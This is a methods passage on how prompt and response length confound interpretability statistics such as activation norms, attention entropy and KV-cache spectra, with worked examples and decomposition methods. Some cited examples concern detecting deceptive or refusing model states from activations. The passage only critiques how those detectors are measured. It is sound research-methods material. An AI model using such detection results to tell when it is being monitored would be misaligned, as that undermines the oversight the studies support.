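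In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) compared the residual rank of honest and deceptive prompts. Residual rank is the share of the states' singular values outside the eight largest, and it tends to rise with length. The deceptive prompts were longer because they contained role-play instructions, so Nyoma matched the lengths by placing repeated "Note:" tokens before the honest prompts. This raised the honest prompts' average rank from 0.160 to 0.179 and lowered the ratio of deceptive to honest rank from 1.49 to 1.33. The deceptive prompt still had the higher rank for all 20 facts tested.

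Nyoma concludes that the difference comes from deception, not length. But the filler removed about a quarter of the difference, and it may not have fully corrected for length. Copies of the same token tend to have similar states, so they add fewer new directions than varied text would. Matching lengths with ordinary sentences would be a stronger test.

Blank space and hidden tokens are not safe substitutes. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, extended multiple-choice exam questions to 4,096 tokens and measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

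| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text hidden from attention | 53.9% |
| Visible blank space | 36.0% |

Hidden filler tokens still count toward position, but later tokens cannot attend to them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used this method to argue that length itself harms performance, with drops of at least 7.9% at 30,000 hidden tokens. Liu reproduced such a drop on exam questions. But in a task that required finding one fact among 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while the same filler did not lower it when visible. Liu attributes the loss to long gaps in position that did not occur in training, and recommends visible neutral text at the same positions as a control.

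Hidden filler also does not reproduce the effect of length on sink share or entropy, because it changes the distance between tokens without adding terms to the softmax denominator. Visible filler adds these terms, and it can change attention and activations even when accuracy stays the same.

Irrelevant text can also influence the model through its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave a GPT model the same numbers with and without irrelevant text and asked it to choose one of three actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the action probabilities shifted by 0.414 on average, compared with 0.069 between repeated measurements. The added text changed the prompt's length, the context and the position of the numbers together, but further controls gave little evidence that the number of characters caused the shift.

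A reasonable approach is to pad the prompts in both categories with varied, ordinary text from the same collection, and to repeat the analysis with several fillers. If the difference between tasks changes with the filler, matching on length has introduced a new confound.

### Writing short and long versions of every task

A crossed design contains short and long prompts in every category, so length and task vary independently. Suppose the first token has a norm of 593, and later tokens have norms of 44 in code and 42 in conversation. The average norms are then as follows.

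| Length | Code | Conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 71.45 | 69.55 | 1.90 |
| 200 tokens | 46.75 | 44.76 | 1.99 |

The task difference is about 2 at both lengths. Comparing short code with long conversations would give a difference of 26.7, and comparing long code with short conversations would give −22.8. The crossed design also shows whether a task difference grows or shrinks with length, which a sample matched at only one length cannot show.

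It is difficult to make a prompt longer without changing the task. TIIF-Bench, a benchmark for image generators, contains short and long versions of each prompt that are supposed to be equivalent. One short version places a cup to the left of a pig, while the long version also describes the cup's material and the mood of the scene. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque found that the long version added requirements in more than 90% of the pairs they analysed, though this figure depends on their decision to count descriptions of atmosphere and texture as requirements.

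### Keeping the final tokens fixed

The paired-suffix design varies the text before a fixed passage and measures only within that passage. Hu and colleagues used it to measure the rise in attention entropy described earlier. For every layer and head, they compared each query with the same query in the shortest prompt. They took absolute differences before averaging so that increases and decreases could not cancel.

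The design keeps the measured words constant, but the earlier text adds content as well as tokens. It also changes the first token unless the researcher keeps a start token at the beginning of the prompt.

On its own, the design measures only the effect of length. To also compare tasks, such as code and conversation, a researcher could put the same set of introductory texts before both, at lengths such as 0, 100 and 400 tokens. If the difference between tasks stays similar at every length, it is unlikely to depend on the amount of preceding text.

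### Counting tokens and checking the match

Prompts with the same number of tokens in one model may differ in length in another. Liu found that a four-digit number takes five tokens in Qwen and SmolLM2 but three in Llama and OLMo. A mathematics prompt with ten such numbers would be 20 tokens longer in Qwen than in Llama, so researchers need to match prompts separately for each model, using its own tokenizer. The count should include the template and any start token, as Nabi's did, especially when the categories use different system messages.

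Prompt categories with the same average length can still have different average activation norms, so researchers should compare their full length distributions, for example with histograms, quantiles and the largest gap between the cumulative distributions.

A non-significant test does not show that the lengths match. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, criticise using tests this way, which they found to be common in research on language and behaviour. Such a test is used to draw conclusions about the populations behind the samples, but the confound comes from the samples themselves, whose lengths the researcher already knows. The test also has little power in small samples. With 20 prompts per category, even a gap of 0.4 between the cumulative length distributions would not be significant at the 5% level. Sassenhagen and Alday suggest including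 the unwanted variable, here length, in a regression instead.

Studies should also report how many prompts they discarded from each category, and how the prompts they kept differ from the discarded ones in difficulty, source and format. Nabi's 400 prompts, for example, probably over-represent short mathematics problems and long factual questions.

Prompts of equal length can still have comparable content at different positions. For example, the question may open one 100-token prompt and end another. *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, compared different ways of building an agent's memory and first padded only the memory text until the full prompts had equal token counts. In a further test of one memory method, it added common text before and after so that the question also began at the same position. The agent's answers still differed, although the change in their correctness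 was close to zero and uncertain. Even with the question aligned, other content can remain at different positions, such as the early line breaks in code that can carry a massive activation in Llama-2-7B.

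## Comparing prompts at the same token positions

Length matching requires researchers to discard or edit prompts. A per-position comparison leaves every prompt unchanged and uses only the token positions that occur in both categories. In a causal model, tokens after position $i$ cannot affect measurements at that position, so the first 20 tokens of a 200-token prompt are directly comparable with a complete 20-token prompt.

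### The procedure

1. Run every prompt in full and record the measurement $m_i$ and the position of each token.
2. At each position, average over all the prompts in a category that reach it. This gives the position profiles $\mu_A(i)$ and $\mu_B(i)$.
3. Keep the positions that enough prompts in both categories reach, for example at least 30 in each.
4. At each remaining position, compute the difference $d(i) = \mu_A(i) - \mu_B(i)$.
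5. To get a single number, average these differences with one set of weights $v_i$ that add up to one: $\bar d = \sum_i v_i\, d(i)$.

In the earlier example of 20-token and 200-token prompts with identical profiles, every $d(i)$ is zero, even though the pooled averages differ by 55%. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly plotted norms by position to separate variation between prompts from variation within a prompt.

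Demographers call the last step standardisation and use it, for instance, to compare the death rates of two populations as if both had the same age structure. The choice of weights matters only if $d(i)$ changes with position, in which case a plot of $d(i)$ is more informative than any single average.

Restricting the range of positions is a weaker control. When Li and colleagues limited an analysis of raw entropy to the first 512 tokens of each response, one group could still contain mostly early tokens and the other mostly late ones. Their prompts could also be up to 1,024 tokens long, so two tokens at the same position in different responses could come after very different amounts of text. For generated tokens, researchers should therefore count positions from the start of the whole sequence.

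Attention entropy needs no normalisation in this procedure. Every query at position $i$ can attend to $i+1$ tokens, so the maximum entropy is $\ln(i+1)$ for both categories. Dividing by this maximum would rescale $d(i)$ without changing its sign or statistical significance. However, it would change the average over positions by giving more weight to early differences. A difference at position 1 would get 7.6 times the weight of an equal difference at position 199.

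### The first token and other sinks

Position 0 is rarely informative about the task. If every prompt begins with the same start token, $d(0)$ is exactly zero, and including it only pulls the average toward zero. Without a start token, $d(0)$ compares the prompts' opening words, which can also affect some heads at every later position. It is best to report position 0 separately.

Leaving out position 0 is even more important when a study pools very short texts. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the averaged states of related words and synonyms. In early tests of causal models, the cosine similarity was about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, even random ones, because one early token dominated the average. The researchers then excluded position 0.

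Other sinks are harder to remove because their positions vary between prompts. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes a rule that classifies a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is many times the average over all tokens, for example 1,000 times. This rule depends on prompt length. Each of the $n$ queries distributes attention weights that sum to one, so the average token receives a total of one and no token can receive more than $n$. No token in a 200-token prompt can therefore reach 1,000 times the average. A threshold on the size of the token's own activations, as in the definition of massive activations, avoids this problem.

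Whichever exclusion rule is used, the remaining tokens should keep their original positions, since they still attend to the tokens left out of the comparison. The number of tokens removed from each category is also worth reporting, because if code has more sinks due to its extra line breaks, excluding those sinks hides a real difference between the prompts.

### Aligning from the start, the end or a landmark

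Tokens at the same position from the start of their prompts can attend to the same number of tokens. Counting from the end instead matches tokens with similar roles, such as the last word of a question or the template's closing marker, but prompt length then affects the comparison again because the matched tokens are at different distances from the start.

A third option is to align prompts by their structure. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) did this to copy activations from one prompt to another. The prompts were 166 and 142 tokens long and identical except for a 24-token sentence about a time limit in the longer one. The paper matched sections such as "situation" and "task" and interpolated positions within them. The extra sentence, at positions 83 to 106, had no counterpart in the shorter prompt.

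This alignment suits their purpose because it pairs tokens with the same content. It leaves a small length effect in comparisons of sink share or entropy, since every token after the extra sentence can attend to 24 more tokens than its counterpart in the shorter prompt. With a sink gap of $g = 6$, the first such token would have a sink share of 0.79 in the longer prompt and 0.83 in the shorter one.

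### Bins, uncertainty and repeated tests

With few prompts, the average at a single position is noisy. Grouping neighbouring positions into bins reduces the noise. Bins that double in width (1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on) work well because position matters most early in a text.

However, wide bins can bring back the length effect. Suppose one category's prompts all end at position 140, while the other's continue past 255. In the bin from 128 to 255, the first category has tokens only at the lower end. For a head that attends evenly to all visible tokens, this alone makes average entropy 0.34 nats lower in the first category than in the second. Computing $d(i)$ at each shared position before averaging within the bin avoids this error.

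The cluster bootstrap works here as it does for pooled averages, except that each sample gives an entire curve $d(i)$. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 such samples of whole questions, each with all its responses, for their main comparisons.

Testing 200 positions separately at the 5% level produces about 10 false positives if the two categories do not differ. Neighbouring positions come from the same prompts, so these false positives tend to form runs that look like a real effect. The simplest solution is to choose one weighted average $\bar d$ in advance and test only that.

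To find out where the categories differ, researchers can use a permutation test on the largest difference:

1. Divide each $d(i)$ by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the category labels among whole prompts, recompute the curve and record its largest absolute value.
3. Repeat this many times. A position passes if its original value is larger than 95% of the recorded maxima.

This works best if every prompt covers the full range of positions, because shuffling then leaves the number of prompts at each position unchanged.

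The number of permutations limits how small a p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how a language model's output layer develops during training, used 20 permutations per test, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. Twenty would be too few for 200 tests with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each test would then need a p-value of 0.00025 or less, which requires at least 3,999 permutations.

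### Splitting a pooled difference into two parts

Position profiles can also show how much of a pooled difference comes from length. Let $w_A(i)$ be the share of category A's tokens that are at position $i$. The average over all of A's tokens is then $\sum_i w_A(i)\,\mu_A(i)$, and the same holds for B. For any four numbers,

$$w_A\mu_A - w_B\mu_B = (w_A - w_B)\,\frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2} + \frac{w_A+w_B}{2}\,(\mu_A-\mu_B).$$

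Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms $w_A\mu_B$ and $w_B\mu_A$ cancel. Adding up over positions splits the pooled difference into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i (w_A - w_B)\,\frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2}}_{\text{due to length}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i \frac{w_A+w_B}{2}\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)}_{\text{due to differences at equal positions}}.$$

The length part is zero if both categories have the same share of tokens at every position. The second part, which is zero if the categories have the same profile, equals the average $\bar d$ from the procedure above, weighted by the mean of the two token shares.

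The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations with different age structures. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of a regression method that economists use to study wage gaps. The algebra also holds for any other averages, including average norms and entropies.

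For example, a dataset might contain 90 code prompts, 80 with 20 tokens and 10 with 200, and 90 conversations of 200 tokens each. Suppose the first token has a norm of 593 in both categories, norms rise slightly along the text, and code norms are 2 higher than conversation norms at every position after the first.

| Positions | Norm, code | Norm, conversation | Token share, code | Token share, conversation | Length part | Equal-position part |
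|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 593 | 593 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 11.86 | 0 |
| 1–19 | 44 | 42 | 0.475 | 0.095 | 16.34 | 0.57 |
| 20–199 | 47 | 45 | 0.500 | 0.900 | −18.40 | 1.40 |
| All | 59.23 | 47.46 | 1 | 1 | 9.80 | 1.97 |

The pooled averages differ by 11.77, of which 9.80 (83%) comes from length and 1.97 from differences at the same token positions. Only the total of the length column is meaningful. Adding 100 to every norm would raise the column's first entry by 2 but leave the total unchanged, because the differences in token share add up to zero.

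The two parts can have opposite signs. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* reports that dengue incidence rose by 24.58 cases per 100,000 people. Higher rates within age groups contributed +43.91, while changes in the population's age structure contributed −19.33. Similarly, if code norms in the prompt example were 2 lower than conversation norms instead of 2 higher, the pooled average for code would still be 7.87 higher. In such cases one part exceeds 100% of the total difference, so reporting both parts in the original units is clearer than using percentages.

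By convention, the length part uses the average of the two profiles. It would be 9.78 with only the code profile and 9.82 with only the conversation profile. The gap between these values is larger when $d(i)$ varies strongly with position. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version of the decomposition that reports this gap separately, as an interaction term.

The split does not identify a cause. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* makes this point about differences between women and men, where the method separates rates from population structure but cannot explain why the rates differ. Similarly, the difference between code and conversation prompts at equal positions may come from vocabulary, formatting or task-specific processing.

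### Positions that only one category reaches

The split is undefined at positions where one category has no tokens. If all the code prompts had 20 tokens, $\mu_A(i)$ would not exist from position 20 onwards, but both parts of the formula use it. Setting the token share $w_A(i)$ to zero does not solve the problem. The terms for such a position become

$$-w_B\,\frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2} + \frac{w_B}{2}(\mu_A-\mu_B) = -w_B\,\mu_B.$$

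Any guess for the missing value $\mu_A$ gives the correct total, because $\mu_A$ cancels when the parts are added, but the guess changes the size of each part. In the example, 90% of conversation tokens are at these positions. Guessing 47 instead of 45 for the missing code norms would move 0.9 from the length part to the equal-position part, with no data to support either guess.

*Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps* (Ñopo, 2008) addresses the same problem for men and women whose characteristics do not fully overlap. The method computes the usual two parts of the wage gap only for combinations of characteristics found in both groups, then adds a part for each group's unmatched members. Each added part is the wage gap between the group's matched and unmatched members, multiplied by the share of the group that is unmatched. Sprengholz and Hamjediers give this formula in slides on software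 for the method.

With 20-token code prompts, the pooled averages are 71.45 for code and 47.46 for conversation, a difference of 24.0. Over positions 0 to 19, the conversation average is 69.55, so the difference at shared positions is only 1.9. The 90% of conversation tokens after position 19 average 45 and account for the remaining $0.9 \times (69.55 - 45) = 22.1$. This 22.1 mixes the effect of length with any task difference at late positions, and further analysis of the same prompts cannot separate the two.

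### Adjusting a correlation for position

Position can also create a correlation between two measurements within a single text if both change with position. Liu, Yan and colleagues had to deal with this when they studied how the first word of a model's reasoning affects the rest. Their "first token" is the first token of the reasoning, which comes after the prompt, not the token at position 0.

Researchers generated reasoning with three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then changed only the first token, for example from "Okay" to "First". At each later position, they measured how much this changed the model's prediction of the next token. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total change. More sensitive positions also tended to give more attention to the first token, with average rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 within a response.

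Both quantities could be higher early in the response because of position alone, so the researchers removed a linear position trend from each. The correlations fell only slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.38.

A straight line fits attention poorly, however, because attention to any one token tends to fall steeply at first and then level off. Suppose a head attends evenly to a 100-token prompt and up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A linear trend then explains only about 69% of the variance in its attention to the first reasoning token. If sensitivity followed the same curve, the residuals for attention and sensitivity would still be perfectly correlated. The adjusted correlations may therefore still contain a position effect. A per-position adjustment would subtract the average over all responses at each position, removing any shared curve, whatever its shape.

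Liu and colleagues give better evidence from an intervention. They blocked attention to the first token at sensitive positions and measured the difference in length between responses that began with "First" and those that began with "Okay". On two sets of mathematics problems, the intervention reduced this difference by 51% to 96%. It worked better than blocking at every third position, even though it affected fewer positions. On the programming problems in HumanEval, blocking at every third position worked better in two of the three models.

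The control blocks positions spread evenly across the response, but sensitive positions are more common near the start. Blocking random positions from the same parts of the response as the sensitive ones would show whether sensitivity matters beyond position.

### Moving a word away from the first position

Sometimes a category of words occurs almost only at one position, which leaves nothing to compare it with at that position. Adding a short prefix can then separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

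Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used this test on Llama-3-8B. They analysed its states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. They used annotated text to select groups of features that were active on each part of speech, such as nouns or pronouns, and checked these groups on simple sentences such as "I see the dog".

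Most of the researchers' sentence templates began with "I", so a feature that responds to the first token would look like a pronoun feature. When they put "1." in front of the sentences, the features that had been active on "I" activated instead on the numeral, which was now the first token. They conclude that some of the selected features respond to the first token position, and that this confounds the results on the simple sentences.

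The paper shows one example and reports the same behaviour in every case tested, all in one model. The size of the effect is unclear because the text describes all the pronoun's features as moving, while the figure caption mentions only several. Even so, the direction of the result is clear, and the test is easy enough to run on any feature that seems specific to a task. For example, if most code prompts begin with "import", a supposed code feature should stay on that word after the prefix is added. Trying several prefixes is worthwhile because each has its own meaning and changes all the states after it.

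### What can still differ at equal positions

Tokens at the same position can belong to different stages of a task. At position 15, the problem statement in a 20-token code prompt is almost complete, while a 200-token conversation may still be at the greeting. A difference between the two could reflect the stage rather than the kind of task. Comparing tokens at the same fraction of the prompt would align the stages better but reintroduce the effect of length. If a difference appears in both comparisons, neither stage nor length is likely to explain it alone.

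If prompts in both categories begin with the same 30 template tokens, the model's states at those positions are identical and $d(i)$ is zero, which lowers the average difference. If the comparison covers 50 positions and $d(i)$ is 2 at each of the last 20, the unweighted average is only 0.8. The average should therefore begin at the first token that can differ, with positions still counted from the start of the sequence.

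Late positions also come only from long prompts, which may be unusual for their category. In the worked example, 10 of the 90 code prompts supply all the code tokens after position 19. Long responses can be unusual too. Among the responses of Liu and colleagues' smallest model to school arithmetic problems, 999 began with "To" or "First" and reached 50 tokens, but only 223 of these reached 200. Accuracy was 82.8% for the 999 and 74.1% for the 223, so the late positions came disproportionately from problems that were hard for the model. A profile can therefore rise or fall along the text just because the mix of responses changes.

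This can be checked because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions. Within one category, the long and short prompts can be compared at early positions that both reach. A difference beyond sampling error means that long prompts already contain different text at the start. In that case, it is safer to compute the whole profile from one fixed set of prompts that all reach the last position compared. The result then applies only to prompts of at least that length.

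## Regression on length, and when it removes a real effect

Regression on length leaves every prompt unchanged and needs only one measurement and one token count per prompt, but researchers must assume a formula for how the measurement depends on length. If the formula is wrong, a false difference can remain. Even if it is right, the regression removes part of a real effect when the task affects the model through length.

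### Residualisation and the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

The usual regression is

$$m = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma f(n) + \text{error},$$

where $m$ is a prompt's measurement, $x$ is 1 for code and 0 for conversation, and $f(n)$ is a chosen function of length. The adjusted difference between the categories is $\beta$.

Researchers residualise by fitting the measurement on $f(n)$ alone and keeping the residuals, the part that the fit leaves over. They then do the same for $x$. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, regressing the first set of residuals on the second gives a slope of exactly $\beta$.

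For example, suppose that norms follow $m = 40 + 0.02n + 2x$, so code norms are 2 higher at any given length.

| Prompt | Length | Norm | $x$ | Residual of norm | Residual of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 44 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 200 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conversation | 200 | 44 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Conversation | 300 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both categories have an average norm of 45, so the raw difference is zero. The slope of the residuals is $(0.5 + 0.5)/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2$, which is the correct difference. This estimate comes entirely from the two 200-token prompts, which length matching would also have kept.

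A common shortcut residualises only the measurement and then compares the categories. Here it gives category averages of 0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1, which is half the true value. In general, it gives $\beta(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the fraction of the variance in $x$ that $f(n)$ explains. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) therefore calls residualising $x$ crucial, while residualising the measurement is optional.

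Gjølbye and colleagues' corrected correlations remove length from the path statistic but not from difficulty. For ordinary linear correlations, this gives a result closer to zero than removing length from both would, but with the same sign. Gjølbye and colleagues use rank correlations, so this holds only approximately for their results.

Regressing residuals on residuals also makes the usual standard errors slightly too small, because the software does not count the parameters from the earlier fits. By the formula in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020), the shortfall is about 5% with 20 prompts and negligible with 200. Running the full regression in one step avoids both problems.

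### Choosing the function of length

The right $f(n)$ depends on how the statistic arises. With a first-token spike and no drift, the average norm in the earlier example is $42 + 551/n$, which is linear in $1/n$. The entropy of the last token's attention is $\ln n$ if that attention is uniform, and the directness of a path with random steps falls as $n^{-1/2}$.

Suppose half the code prompts have 20 tokens and half have 100, while half the conversations have 100 and half have 400. Suppose also that the model treats both categories the same way. The table shows the difference (code minus conversation) that remains after regression on each function of length. Lengths are given in steps.

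| Statistic | Unadjusted | $n$ | $\ln n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average norm with a spike | 13.1 | 7.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Entropy with even attention | −1.50 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Directness with random steps | 0.087 | 0.038 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.011 |

Every nonzero value is false. Linear regression on $n$ leaves more than half of the difference in norms. Regression on the logarithm of $n$ removes almost all of the difference in directness, which fits Gjølbye and colleagues' finding that their corrections using $\ln N$ and $N^{-1/2}$ agree closely.

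Some statistics need several terms or a transformation. If norms have both a spike and a logarithmic drift, the regression needs both $1/n$ and $\ln n$. For the sink share, the softmax formula gives $\ln\bigl(s/(1-s)\bigr) = g - \ln i$, so regressing the log-odds on $\ln i$ is better than regressing the share on $n$.

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the mechanism to model how much attention a response gives to its prompt. If attention were even, a prompt of $p$ tokens in a sequence of $s$ tokens would receive a share of $p/s$. The reference curve multiplies this baseline by a fitted function of the logarithms of the prompt and response lengths.

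If the mechanism is unclear, plotting the residuals against length separately for each category can reveal a poor fit. Gjølbye and colleagues found that their residuals depended little on length for directness, but moderately for the variability of the path's curvature.

### When the categories have different slopes

A single $\gamma$ assumes that length has the same effect in both categories. If code norms drift faster than conversation norms, the regression needs an interaction term:

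$$m = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma f(n) + \delta\,x f(n) + \text{error}.$$

The difference between the categories is now $\beta + \delta f(n)$, which changes with length. Suppose norms follow $42 + 2\ln(n/20)$ in code and $42 + \ln(n/20)$ in conversation. The difference is zero at 20 tokens and 2.3 at 200. With $f(n) = \ln n$, the regression gives $\beta = -3.0$, but this is the difference for one-token prompts, which is of no interest. Researchers should instead report the difference at several lengths that both categories cover.

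*Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* tested whether instructions to adopt a persona change the singular values of the key-value cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens) in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The instructions had five levels of intensity, from neutral to a full character voice. After a linear correction for length, 9 of 16 comparisons were significant. When the researchers added an interaction term, which lets the slope on length differ between conditions, every AUROC fell below 0.55, close to chance. They concluded that all of these effects came from the difference in slopes.

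An interaction term can reveal different slopes, but a fall to chance after this correction is weak evidence that no real difference exists. Fitting a separate line to each group makes the residuals average zero in both groups whatever the data, so no difference in averages can remain. Using a common intercept does not solve this. If all prompts have between 190 and 210 tokens, a constant difference of 2 is almost the same as 0.01 times the length of the code prompts, so the interaction term absorbs it.

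The researchers also corrected a false specificity result caused by extracting features inconsistently between arms of the experiment, a kind of error that regression on length can't repair. In November 2026, the developer of styxx, a Python package, withdrew a result about how similarly six small models represent concepts because of a similar problem at position 0. One of the eight prompt templates was a single word, so in the Qwen and Phi models, which add no start token, a one-token word carried the first-token spike. The original analysis adjusted for similarity between the words, but this did not remove the problem.

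After the persona researchers made the extraction consistent, one effect remained. The kurtosis of the singular values, a measure of how extreme the largest ones are, rose with persona intensity (rank correlation 0.67). This effect appeared in the change in the cache between reading the prompt and generating the response. The researchers distinguish it from the effect of longer responses, but kurtosis can depend on the number of tokens, so comparing responses of equal length would be a stronger test.

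Edrington, Lyra and Watson also used the cache's singular values, in 16 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. After residualising on token count, they report AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.995 for detecting states such as deception and refusal within a model. Spectral entropy generalised best across architectures. Its maximum grows as $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, until $n$ reaches the number of dimensions, so a correction linear in $n$ may leave some of the length effect. Repeating the analysis with $\ln n$ and separate slopes would show how much the accuracy depends on the form of the correction.

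### When lengths do not overlap

Regression can produce an estimate even if every code prompt is shorter than every conversation, but the estimate then depends on extrapolation. Suppose code prompts have 20 or 40 tokens, conversations have 200 or 400, and average norms follow $42 + 551/n$ in both. The unadjusted difference, code minus conversation, is 18.6. Regression on $n$ reduces it to 14.9, regression on $\ln n$ changes it to −6.6, and regression on $1/n$ gives the correct answer of zero. No prompts have between 40 and 200 tokens, so the data can't be used to check which curve is right in that range.

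Partial overlap makes the estimate less precise. If length explains 90% of the variance in category, 10% remains after residualisation, and the standard error of $\beta$ is about 3.2 times what it would be if length and category were unrelated. Restricting the analysis to shared lengths reduces extrapolation but, like length matching, discards data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same trade-off in predicting people's strength from brain data, with sex as the confound. Matching women and men on strength removes the confound but leaves fewer people and a narrower range of strength to train the model on.

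### Length as an outside cause

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that an adjusted difference is, algebraically, a coefficient computed from residuals. Readers may interpret it as the effect of the task with everything else held equal, but whether this causal interpretation is valid depends on why the lengths differ.

Suppose a researcher takes code prompts from a set of one-line exercises and conversations from a log of long chats. The choice of datasets, not the model, determines the lengths. If the question is whether the model processes code differently from conversation, length is an outside cause of the difference, so adjusting for it is right.

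Prompt length can be part of the task, even though the model doesn't control it. A debugging request, for example, has to include the program, which usually makes it longer than other prompts. Adjusting for length then estimates how the model would process debugging requests if they were as short as other prompts, which may not be what the researcher wants to know.

### Length as a step through which the task acts

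The model determines the length of its response but not of the prompt, so adjusting for response length can remove part of a real effect. Suppose hard problems raise the average activation norm by 2 directly and also lead to responses 300 tokens longer, with each additional 100 tokens raising the norm by 1. The total effect is 5, but only 2 remains after adjusting for length. Gjølbye and colleagues write that length correction "changes the object of analysis". Which value is right depends on whether the question is how activations differ between hard and easy problems, or whether they differ for reasons other than response length.

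Adjusting for response length can also create an effect if something unmeasured influences both length and the norm. In the following example, difficulty and uncertainty each add 500 tokens to a response, but only uncertainty raises the norm.

| Problem | Model uncertain? | Response length | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | 500 | 42 |
| Easy | Yes | 1,000 | 44 |
| Hard | No | 1,000 | 42 |
| Hard | Yes | 1,500 | 44 |

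Easy and hard problems both have an average norm of 43, so difficulty has no effect. But at 1,000 tokens, the model's uncertainty is high on the easy problem and low on the hard one. A regression on difficulty and length therefore wrongly estimates that difficulty lowers the norm by 2, an error called collider bias. This bias could also contribute to the change of sign in Gjølbye and colleagues' corrected correlations, since problems that produce equally long responses may differ in ways other than difficulty.

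More data of the same kind would not solve this, because the regression fits the four rows perfectly. An experiment that sets response length directly, for example by stopping all responses after 500 tokens, would avoid selecting unusual problems at each length.

### Length as something the model represents

Models also represent the length of their own output. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors, called probes, to estimate response length from a model's states. For Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic problems, a probe on the last prompt token had an average error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median length. A predictor that used only prompt length and word frequencies had an error of 50.5, so these surface features account for about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

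During the response, a second probe estimated how many tokens remained. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens when the model wrote "Wait" and fell by an average of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. This suggests that the model revises the expected length of its response when it reconsiders an answer. But the comparison does not rule out that the probe is only responding to the word "Wait".

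Merzouk and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the states of Llama-3.1-8B or subtracted it from them, and responses became longer or shorter accordingly. This is evidence that the direction affects length as well as predicting it. They tested this intervention on one dataset and chose the layer after trying three.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, traced a mechanism for tracking length in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to write sentences that had a given number of words and ended in a given word. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and the combined norm of what they read was highest just before the sentence reached that length.

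Copying the state at the "-word" token of "10-word" from a prompt with a short target into one with a longer target tests whether the model uses this information. From about layer 4 to layer 18, the copied state made the model much more likely to write the final word at the shorter length. The model also infers target lengths from context, such as earlier strings of equal length, and stores them at the mark that ends each string.

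In such cases, adjusting for length can remove the effect being studied. The number of remaining tokens is the total length minus the position, so adjusting for both length and position removes any linear effect of the number remaining. Similarly, regressing on target length would remove part of the countdown signal. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* describes a related problem in biology, where shared processes make signal and confound hard to distinguish.

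Changing only the target length avoids this problem. Prompts asking for a 10-word and a 20-word sentence can have the same number of tokens, and the model may begin both sentences with the same words. If it does, the same number of tokens is visible at the ninth word of each sentence, so a difference in the heads' output must come from the target length.

### Predicting whether code will work

Adjusting for length does not remove every signal. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and recorded the model's hidden state at the last prompt token, before it wrote any code. A linear classifier then used these states to predict whether the code would pass its tests. The AUROC was 0.881 with the original states and 0.842 after a linear correction for prompt length. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

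Di Cicco fitted a separate correction for each of the state's 2,560 entries, using only the training tasks, and then applied it to the test tasks. This prevents the test tasks from influencing the classifier. Brain researchers use the same procedure. *Family lexicon*, for example, uses it to remove the effect of the length of people's and places' names from brain recordings.

A linear correction can leave a nonlinear dependence on length in the states. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* addresses this problem for other confounds by also removing squared and interaction terms, such as age squared and sex times age. But the remaining dependence on length cannot by itself explain Di Cicco's result of 0.842, because three nonlinear models that used only prompt length scored no higher than 0.657.

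Harder tasks may need longer descriptions, so removing the effect of length may also remove useful information about difficulty. The fall of 0.039 therefore does not measure how much of the original signal was false. The reported margin of error, about 0.01, is probably too small because it comes from 50 splits of the same 444 tasks.

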